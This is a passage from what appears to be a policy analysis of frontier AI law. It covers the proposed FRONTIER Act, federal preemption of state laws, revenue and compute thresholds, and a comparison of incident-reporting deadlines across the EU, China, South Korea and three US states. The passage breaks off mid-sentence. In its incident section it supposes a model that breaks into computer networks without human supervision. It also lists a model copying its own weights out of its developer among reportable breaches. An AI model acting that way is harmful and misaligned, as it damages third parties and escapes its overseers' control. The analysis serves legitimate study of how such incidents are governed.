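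It makes sense to classify the benchmarks, since they could show attackers what to look for. There seems to be less reason to keep secret which companies participate or how long the government had each model. Without that information, nobody outside the arrangement can tell whether a released model went through it.

The Commerce Department has separate agreements, also voluntary, for testing models before public release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that those three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic, which renegotiated their 2024 agreements.

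The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 creates no enforceable duty at any stage of development. It is unconfirmed whether its commitments refer to particular stages, such as training or release.

### Duties under the FRONTIER Act

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would make several duties compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the three state laws, and would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to supervise these developers.

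The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Duty | Who would have it | When |
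|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at deployment |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours after discovery if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Disclosure statement | Large | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, starting one year after enactment |
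| Frontier AI framework | Large | From one year after enactment |
| Compliance audit | Large | Every year, starting one year after enactment |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Assessment by a licensed verifier | Very large | Continuously, with reports at least every six months |

Developers that first qualify as large after enactment would have at least 90 days to meet the three duties that start a year after enactment.

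Most of this copies the state laws, including their timing. A company must file the disclosure statement before development, but like New York's, the statement identifies the company and its owners and doesn't describe any planned training run. The start-up in the earlier examples wouldn't need to file one because it spends far less than $1 billion. But it would still have to publish a transparency report when it released its model in November, and unlike under SB 53, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it didn't.

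Developers that first released a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publishing that report, as long as they sent it to the Under Secretary by the original publication deadline. This would suit the trusted-partner releases in Executive Order 14409. In the example of the 20 banks, the government would get the report by 1 October and the public by 2 November.

The licensed verifiers would go further than Illinois's auditors, who mainly check whether a company complies with the state's rules and its own framework. A verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Those risks would include ones from internal use, so a verifier could report a serious weakness while only the company's staff had access to the model.

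### Federal power to stop development

Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would let a regulator halt a dangerous project. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

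This is the bill's most important provision for models before release, but the bill's definitions may keep it from applying at the start of training. Like Illinois's SB 315, the bill doesn't count operations that a developer only intends to use, so a developer could argue that the Secretary has no power over a training run until it passes 10^26 operations.

Section 8 would also bar any federal official, including the president, from using other means to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. To make a company suspend a model on that ground, the government would have to give written reasons and, if the company asked, hold a hearing.

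### What section 9(b) would do to state laws

Preemption means federal law overrides state law. Section 9(b) would prohibit states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting.

The word "new" is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53's duties would not be new if Congress passed the bill, because they have applied since January 2026. But the sponsors intended the clause to cover SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names it, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

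On the sponsors' reading, states could no longer require transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports or audits, and probably could not require registration. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they don't fall into any of the three areas. The bill also preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, so California could pursue a public nuisance case like the one it brought against OpenAI in November.

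Section 9 would end the state duties as soon as the bill became law, but several federal duties would start later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the government would have until 28 August to open a channel for incident reports, and companies wouldn't need federal frameworks until March 2028. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, supported the bill but wanted state laws to continue until their federal replacements were ready. This gap would be easy to close without giving up a national standard.

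### The November revision and rival bills

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal law but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in the July bill, but it also protects whistleblowers. If a court compared the laws duty by duty, California would lose its reporting deadline and keep its whistleblower rules. If it compared them as a whole, the outcome would depend on how it weighed each duty.

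The revision would also cover recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build new models with little human input. Lau and colleagues report that companies would have to disclose such work and have it audited. These duties could apply while a model was still in-house, but their timing depends on the unreleased text. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

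The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a company publish its transparency report on release day. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would require audits of high-risk systems for political bias and override only state laws that conflict with it. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Beyer have outlined another bill. It is unconfirmed whether any of these proposals would require notice before a training run.

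### Executive action against state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to weaken state AI laws without Congress. The order directed the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

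An executive order can't repeal a state statute. A developer that ignored SB 53 because of the order would still risk a penalty unless a court ruled against the law or Congress overrode it. The funding condition pressures legislators but doesn't change any company's duties.

The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the Act in May, before any court ruled. The result may encourage the administration to threaten other states, but it sets no precedent against the frontier laws.

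On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Whether the FTC has adopted the statement is unconfirmed.

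Even if courts accepted the FTC's general theory, it would be hard to apply to the frontier laws. Executive Order 14409 imposes no duty on developers that conflicts with the state laws, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing. A developer can give the NSA access to its model and still publish the report that California requires.

### Arguments over preemption

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that differing state rules and definitions raise costs, especially for small businesses, and may lead some to withdraw from a state. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but CCIA assumes this faster adoption without demonstrating it.

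The estimate is about AI laws in general, and CCIA counted 131 that passed in 2025 alone. It gives little reason to override three frontier laws that share most of their wording and apply to few companies. Schruers's concern about small businesses also applies less to these laws, because their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

A better argument for a federal law is that catastrophic risks cross state borders. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposes broad preemption but agrees that the federal government should handle such risks (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A national regulator could also use classified information and stop a training run wherever it took place.

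A national regulator doesn't have to mean weaker rules. The sponsors' June draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI criticised the draft, arguing that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. Fiefia objected to the length of the block, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

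More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove preemption from the June draft (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)). A federal minimum that states could exceed would answer much of their objection, but companies would still have to follow stricter state laws. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add stricter laws.

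### After the November elections

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote by the full House in December. The House had not passed the bill by 4 December. If Congress doesn't enact it before the session ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

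Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This makes the July version of section 9(b) less likely to pass and Trahan's floor more likely to. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, which is about 31 more votes than Democrats have in the House and 11 more than they have in the Senate.

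## Whether a law attaches to the company, the model or the service

The FRONTIER Act would sort developers by revenue and spending, whereas the EU AI Act classifies each model and takes little account of its developer's size. This difference affects when duties can begin. A law can impose duties on a company at any point, because the company exists before its next model does. A duty on a model can't begin until somebody is at least planning that model, and a duty on a service begins around the time the service launches.

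| Law | What its duties attach to | Test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Each general-purpose model | 10^25 FLOP or designation for the upper tier |
| South Korea, Article 32 | Each AI system | 10^26 operations and two further conditions |
| China, Interim Measures | Each public service | Ability to influence public opinion |
| California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | The company for some duties, each deployed model for others | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |

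Under the state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model, and some of its duties then don't depend on any further model. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the New York law doesn't cover companies that only license, host or build on other developers' models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that New York exempts universities engaged in academic research, but California doesn't.

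### Standing duties and duties that start again

Under SB 53, a company that trained a frontier model in 2026 is still a frontier developer in 2027, even if it has no training run under way. If it is large, it must keep following its framework and sending the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

Suppose a large developer releases three new models in 2027 and none in 2028. In California, it must review its framework at least once a year, and on the standard schedule its summaries are due four times a year. It publishes three transparency reports in 2027 and none in 2028. In the EU, it notifies the Commission three times in 2027. In 2028 it must still manage the risks of those three models, but the Act imposes no duties for a fourth model until the company knows that model will pass 10^25 FLOP.

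A Chinese filing usually stays with the service when the company replaces the model behind it.

Standing duties cover the months between releases better, but they can be very general. A framework describes how a company tests its models but may contain no results for the model customers are about to use. That is a good reason to keep the reports on individual models as well.

### Three difficult cases

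Consider three developers:

- A new laboratory has $3 billion from investors and no revenue last year. It trains a model above 10^26 operations and releases it.
- A company with $2 billion in revenue has a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It uses that model's outputs to train a much smaller one (distillation) and releases the small one.
- A trading firm with $3 billion in revenue trains a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations, uses it to trade, and never releases it.

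| Law | Laboratory without revenue | Distilled model | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | All duties for models with systemic risk | Ordinary duties; more if the total passes 10^25 or the Commission designates the model | Probably none, unless its use counts as placement on the market |
| South Korea | Safety duties, if the model meets the other conditions | Probably none under Article 32 | Probably none under Article 32 |
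| China | Filing, if it opens a public service there | The same | None |
| California | Basic duties, without the Act's civil penalty | No transparency report for this model | Framework and summaries, but no transparency report |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Basic duties, no registration | No transparency report for this model | Registration and summaries; framework, in Illinois from 2028 |

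The laboratory's investors don't make it a large developer, because the state laws add only the revenue of affiliates, which must control the laboratory, be under its control or share a controller with it. Suppose the laboratory releases its model in November 2027 and earns $80 million by the end of that year and $900 million in 2028. Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, the laboratory becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029, 14 months after release. Under Illinois law, it would not have to hire an auditor for another 90 days.

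Most of the state duties don't apply to the distilled model, even though its developer is large, because the framework only has to cover the developer's "frontier models". If the small model has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The state laws don't seem to count the compute used to train the larger model if the small one is trained from scratch. If the company instead removes some of the larger model's parameters and trains the rest further, the original run probably counts, since these laws include later modifications to "a preceding foundation model".

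The first version of New York's law would have closed this gap. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* reports that this version set a minimum cost of $5 million for distilled models. At $2 per chip-hour on the chips in the earlier examples, the small model would cost about $8.3 million, which is above that minimum.

Protection for employees who warn about the distilled model may also differ by state. California's whistleblower rules refer to all foundation models, but Illinois's SB 315 defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so protection under it is doubtful.

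The EU compute total includes generating private synthetic data but not training the larger model that produced it, so the total depends on how the company made its training data. If the larger model has 500 billion parameters and produced all 10 trillion tokens, generating them took about 10^25 FLOP, and the total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold. If it produced only a tenth of the tokens, the total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

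The law firm post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the larger model's compute counts towards a distilled model's total when determining whether the distilled model is general-purpose. If the Commission counted compute the same way for systemic risk, any model distilled from one above 10^25 FLOP would fall in the systemic-risk tier.

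For the trading firm, the outcome under EU law could depend on whose money it trades. If it invests for clients in the Union, the Commission could call the model essential to a service for third parties. A firm that trades only its own money has a better claim to the exemption for internal processes.

### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier laws should apply mainly to companies rather than models. Their sample wording, which uses an illustrative threshold, would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year.

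Supporters of attaching the law to the company mainly argue that some dangers don't come from a single model. A rival government might steal an algorithmic secret and use it to build its own model, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. SB 53 covers some of these dangers by requiring a framework to address internal governance and the security of unreleased weights, but the framework's ten required subjects don't expressly include algorithmic secrets.

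Models can also be more dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a powerful model that can carry out long tasks but lacks specialized knowledge of biological threats, and a weaker one that has dangerous biological data. A regulator that examined each model separately could miss what the two can do together.

Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. The company would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and between those reports it would report major decisions likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially. California's failure to define "substantially modified" would then matter much less, though someone would still have to decide which decisions are major.

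Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory usually doesn't become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later. The comparison with banks fits a chatbot that its developer updates and monitors every day, but it fits less well for a model whose parameters anyone can download.

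A spending test also takes effect earlier than a revenue test, because companies spend money before and during training, while revenue from a model usually comes after release. A company that plans in January to spend $1.5 billion that year would be covered by the sample wording immediately, perhaps before it had chosen the size of its next model. The trading firm would also be covered if it spent enough.

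Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, and describes a version whose rules would bind all frontier developers.

### Objections to revenue and spending tests

Neither a developer's revenue nor its spending measures how dangerous its models are. The $500 million threshold in the state laws counts gross revenue from any business, so a supermarket chain above it that trained one frontier model would have more duties than a specialist laboratory below it with a far more capable model. The threshold is easier to defend as a measure of who can afford compliance, and SB 53 describes the intended group as "well-resourced frontier developers".

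New entrants are a more serious problem for a spending test, which would catch a laboratory that spends its $3 billion quickly but miss the start-up from the earlier examples, whose training run costs about $167 million. Companies behind the frontier may matter too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* finds that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year.

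Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-level rules may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread this widely, but they argue that the companies at the frontier would still pose distinctive risks. They recommend investing in protecting critical infrastructure against other risks. California's legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation.

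Firms can also restructure to avoid a revenue test. Moving the AI laboratory into a subsidiary without revenue doesn't work under the state laws, because they count affiliates' revenue, but a spin-off with no common control could escape the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts and regulators to handle bad-faith schemes, as they do in banking and labour law, partly because so few companies are at the frontier that any scheme would be obvious.

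The affiliate rule doesn't cover compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and passes it to a sister company, which adds 3 × 10^25. Neither has used more than 10^26 itself. New York and Illinois can treat them as one developer, since both define a "person" to include a group "acting in concert". California's SB 53 has no such definition, so the state would need to persuade a court to treat the two as one.

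A law could apply its heavier duties to anyone who meets either a spending test or a compute test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's discussion of mixed triggers leaves this option open. Such a law would cover start-ups and laboratories without revenue. It would also cover more small companies as compute became cheaper, so it would need regular revision.

### What compute thresholds miss

Developers used to improve models mainly by making pre-training larger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited regulators because they could track the scarce chips and energy involved and roughly predict a model's capabilities from the size of the training run.

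OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, weakened the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering, and it performs better with more time to reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming but almost certainly used too little compute to be covered by SB 1047.

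The EU and the three states count the compute used for reinforcement learning, which partly addresses the problem it poses for their laws. But reinforcement learning can produce large gains from relatively little compute, so counting it doesn't restore the old relationship between training compute and capability. None of these thresholds includes *inference compute*, the computation a model uses to answer a question. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could outperform one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 by reasoning for longer, and still be below California's threshold.

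Better algorithms have a similar effect. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today could be matched in two years by one that takes 3 × 10^25. California's threshold would cover the first model but not the second.

OpenAI's newer flagship, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training. If OpenAI had continued its earlier trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Compute can therefore rank models in the wrong order, though this changes which models a law covers only if the law's threshold lies between the totals for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5.

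Epoch's figures cover only the final training run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. This favours a test based on the company's overall spending.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that developers know a model's approximate compute, but not its capabilities, before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a test based on dangerous capabilities would give companies a reason not to look for them. The EU combines the two approaches by also letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. Its criteria for doing so include the number of parameters and the size of the data set, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

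Compute thresholds can also cover too many models. By February 2025, Epoch had counted OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral AI's Large 2 among the models above 10^25 FLOP, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports "only a handful" of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Epoch's current totals for the two thresholds are unconfirmed.

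### Fine-tuning and changes to the thresholds

Each law counts a developer's own fine-tuning towards its model's total, except China's, which has no compute count. They differ when another company does the fine-tuning. Take the earlier South Korean example of a company that adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations to somebody else's model, trained with 9 × 10^25:

- In the EU, it stays below the one-third mark and normally doesn't become a provider.
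- In California and New York, it probably isn't a frontier developer, because the definition refers to compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". Illinois's wording is less clear.
- In South Korea, the draft notice would give it the safety duties if the model met the other conditions.
- In China, it must file if it offers the result to the public as a service that can influence opinion.

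South Korea's threshold is in an enforcement decree, which the government can amend without a vote in the National Assembly. In the EU, Article 51 lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, for example to account for better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but the European Parliament or the Council can block the act.

In the American states, only the legislature can change the figure. California's Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on the compute threshold and the revenue test, starting by 1 January 2027, and must take account of any federal definition. New York's DIGIT office can recommend changes in its annual reports from January 2028. Illinois's first report isn't due until January 2029. If the projections are right, well over 30 models will have passed 10^26 operations by then.

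## Deadlines compared on one model

The laws also differ in how soon a developer has to act, which is easiest to see when one company has to obey all of them. Consider an American company with $2 billion in revenue that is building its first frontier model and will offer it everywhere. On 1 February 2027 it decides how large the model will be. After that:

- Training starts on 1 March. It passes 10^25 operations about 4 March and 10^26 about 30 March, and ends on 15 April.
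- Staff start using the model on 1 May, and outside testers get access on 20 May.
- The company releases the model on 1 July and discovers a reportable incident on 10 July.

This example assumes that every rule already applies, including the Illinois duties that start in 2028 and South Korea's draft notice on incidents. In fact, on 4 December 2026 the New York and Illinois laws are signed but not yet in force, and it is unconfirmed whether South Korea has adopted the notice. The company in the example does some of its development in New York and Illinois and counts the three-month periods for its internal-use summaries from 1 March. The dates below do not account for public holidays or time zones.

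### From planning to release

| Date in 2027 | What is due | Under which law |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Notice of the planned model | EU AI Act |
| Before 1 March | Disclosure statement | New York, Illinois |
| 1 March | Published frontier AI framework | California, New York, Illinois |
| 1 June, then 1 September | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | California, New York, Illinois |
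| Between 30 June and 1 October | First results of risk management, if the model meets all of Article 32's conditions | South Korea |
| Before 1 July | Generative AI filing and security assessment (in practice) | China |
| Before 1 July | Appointment of a representative in the Union | EU AI Act |
| 1 July | Transparency report | California, New York, Illinois |
| 1 July | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | EU AI Act |
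| 15 July | Algorithm filing | China |

The EU code is voluntary and Executive Order 14110 has been revoked, so their dates are given separately. The order's dates follow the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never adopted.

| Date in 2027 | What would be due | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Confirmed safety framework, with a copy to the AI Office by 22 March | EU code |
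| 15 April | Notice of the training run, with details 30 days after the government asks for them | Revoked US order |
| 1 July, or 22 July with an interim report | Model report | EU code |

A government learns about this model before training starts only through the European notice. The New York and Illinois statements arrive at about the same time, but they describe the company and its owners rather than the model. The American order was meant to give early warning, but its first notice would have come on the day training ended, because the company made its plan just after the January reporting date.

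Between 1 March and 1 June, no binding law requires the company to send a regulator anything. In those three months it finishes training the model, gives it to its staff and brings in outside testers. If the European Commission treated the internal use as placement on the market, the EU documents would be due on 1 May instead of 1 July, but the company would probably dispute that interpretation.

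The outside testing doesn't start any deadline, because none of the three states counts it as deployment. Illinois's exception for developing and evaluating a model also covers "researching" it, so a university group studying the model for its own purposes would fit that exception more easily than the other two states' exceptions.

Most of the documents about the model itself are due at release. The company can publish one transparency report for all three states, but Illinois requires the risk summaries in it to be machine-readable, to make the company's claims easier to verify.

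### How long a developer has after an incident

Suppose that at noon on 10 July the company discovers that its model, acting without human supervision, has broken into computer networks in several countries, including the company's own network in China. The damage exceeds $1 billion. Suppose also that the attack counts as an incident under every law and that the company knows at once that its model was responsible.

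| Rule | Time for the first report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4 hours, or 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure | 4 p.m. on 10 July |
| South Korea, draft notice | 24 hours | Noon on 11 July |
| California, New York and Illinois, if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | Noon on 11 July |
| New York and Illinois, other incidents | 72 hours | Noon on 13 July |
| EU code, for a cyberattack | 5 days | 15 July |
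| California, other incidents | 15 days | 25 July |

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. The New York State Senate's text gives 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test and requires developers to report to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

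The 24-hour rule is almost the same in all three states. A developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, once it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That may be days after it discovers the incident itself. Telling the police doesn't seem to replace the ordinary report to the state office, since the office has to review incidents and publish yearly totals, and it can't do either for an incident that only the police know about. A developer could argue otherwise in California and New York, because their ordinary deadlines are "subject to" the 24-hour rule, a phrase the Illinois text doesn't contain. A careful company would make both reports in every state.

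None of these deadlines applies to an incident that involves only a smaller model, such as the distilled one in the previous section. California and Illinois encourage developers to report such incidents anyway, but New York's Act does not.

The EU's AI Act sets no number of days for reporting a serious incident. Under *Recital 115*, a developer whose model causes one should report it "without undue delay". The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk systems but not the separate duty on general-purpose models, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. A company that hasn't signed the code therefore has to judge for itself what delay is "undue".

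For signatories, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* sets a limit for each kind of harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to somebody's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

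Companies have longer to report a death than a power cut, plausibly because it takes longer to trace a death to a model, while an infrastructure failure can spread within hours. If an attack on a power grid also killed someone, the company would have to report the disruption within two days and could add the death by the tenth day.

The code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define. After the first report, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the company reports on 15 July and resolves the incident on 20 August, its update is due by 12 August and its final report by 19 October.

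**South Korea.** The 24 hours start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If it files its first report on 11 July, the description of its initial response is due by 18 July and the full explanation by 26 July.

**China.** China's deadlines come from general cybersecurity rules. These took effect on 1 November 2025 and cover every network operator in China, including foreign ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). The provincial internet regulator has an hour to report a major incident to the national one, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025), so the national regulator could know about the attack by 5 p.m. on 10 July. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report, and the authority that receives the report has 30 minutes to pass it on,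 so the national regulator could know by 1:30 p.m.

Law firms disagree about whether the rules cover minor incidents. Mayer Brown and Morgan Lewis read the rules as covering only incidents above a certain severity, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* describes the deadlines as applying to every cybersecurity incident. The disagreement affects whether a company must report a brief failure, but not whether it must report a billion-dollar attack.

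China's incident reporting rules cover events that harm networks, information systems or the data and applications in them, according to DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025). A model's attack on a network would easily qualify, but its helping somebody make a nerve agent probably wouldn't.

### What starts each period

In the example, the company learned everything at once. In a real investigation it would probably learn the facts over several days:

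| Date | What the company learns | Which periods start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Somebody has broken into its network in China; it doesn't know who or how | China |
| 12 July | Logs suggest that its own model did it | EU code; South Korea, if a suspicion is enough |
| 14 July | The model acted without supervision, and damage elsewhere exceeds $1 billion | New York and Illinois |
| 20 July | An internal committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident | California, on the reading that suits the company best |

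China's first report is due on 10 July because the period starts when the operator discovers or becomes aware of the incident, as CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* explains. The period starts even if the operator doesn't know that AI was involved.

The EU code's five-day deadline runs from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's *involvement*, and here it ends on 17 July. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, so the company can't wait for proof.

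New York and Illinois require a reasonable belief that the event was a critical safety incident, which takes more facts than knowing that the model was involved. Their 72 hours start on 14 July and also end on 17 July. The EU code's period is two days longer but starts two days earlier, so comparing only the lengths can be misleading.

New York's text also mentions a determination, but the earlier deadline, based on reasonable belief, should still apply. If the developer could choose between the two starting points, it could wait for its committee's determination and report by 23 July. The reasonable-belief test would then almost never matter, because a company normally learns the facts before it reaches a conclusion about them. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* also describes New York's deadline as based on reasonable belief, and notes that it can require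 a report before anyone has confirmed any harm.

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". The company could argue that it discovered the critical safety incident only on 20 July, when its committee concluded that one had occurred, so its report is due on 4 August. The Attorney General could reply that the company had discovered the incident by 14 July, when it knew all the relevant facts, so the report is due on 29 July. The Attorney General's reading seems better, because the company's reading would let a company extend its deadline by delaying a meeting.

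In South Korea the report could be due on 13 July or as late as 21 July, depending on whether "aware" means a first suspicion or a confirmed finding. The rules' deadlines for the same attack range from 10 July to 4 August.

All these tests depend on what the company knows, so a company that never checks its logs might never have to report. The EU code deals with this most directly. Signatories agree to keep records before anything goes wrong, and to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. In the three states, a large developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but the company chooses the method. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state offices, so a victim might report an incident before the developer does.

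### Early warning against complete reports

The California and New York legislatures gave nearly the same reason for requiring incident reports: authorities need prompt information about new and continuing risks. Yet California gives developers five times as long to file them as New York does.

A short deadline is most useful when an incident can happen again elsewhere. If a flaw in the model's safeguards led to the attack, every other customer is using a model with the same flaw. New York would know about the attack on 13 July and could help warn them, while California might have to wait another 12 days. The 24-hour rule covers only imminent death or serious injury, so it wouldn't shorten that wait for an attack that was about to empty thousands of bank accounts.

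The main objection to short deadlines is that early reports are often incomplete or wrong. In the investigation above, the company initially thought it had an ordinary break-in, and a report to an AI regulator on 10 July would have contained nothing about AI. Reporting can also take time from the engineers who know most about an incident while they are trying to stop it. If companies report doubtful events to be safe, the state offices have to review those reports too.

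This objection has less force against the state laws because they require little information. A report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. The reporting mechanisms in all three states also cover whether the incident was associated with internal use. A company can write such a report in three days. California's 15 days would be easier to defend if the state required an analysis of the cause.

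Under the EU code and South Korea's draft, developers provide basic facts first and a fuller explanation later, which seems the best approach. The three states allow developers to amend their reports but don't require it. If the company blamed a hacker on 13 July and learned in August that its own training methods were at fault, it wouldn't have to send New York a correction under the Act's reporting section. New York's DIGIT office could close this gap, because its rulemaking powers refer to information after an incident.

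A more practical complaint is that companies have to report the same incident many times. In the first version of the example, where the company knows everything at noon on 10 July, it has to file 11 reports: two in China (CMS describes a second one after the operator has resolved the incident), three in South Korea, three under the EU code and one in each of the three American states. The Illinois report also goes to two offices. The company can reuse much of the text, but each regulator has its own questions and its own test for which incidents count. The EU code reduces the work slightly by letting signatories combine similar incidents from the same reporting period.

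California's longer deadline makes little difference to this company. The company has to write a report for New York and Illinois by 13 July, and sending California the same text takes almost no extra effort. New York's office may also share the report with other governments. The extra time mainly helps developers that don't have to report to New York or Illinois.

### When a federal report can replace a state one

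All three states have provisions to reduce duplication if the federal government sets its own rules on incident reporting. In California the procedure is:

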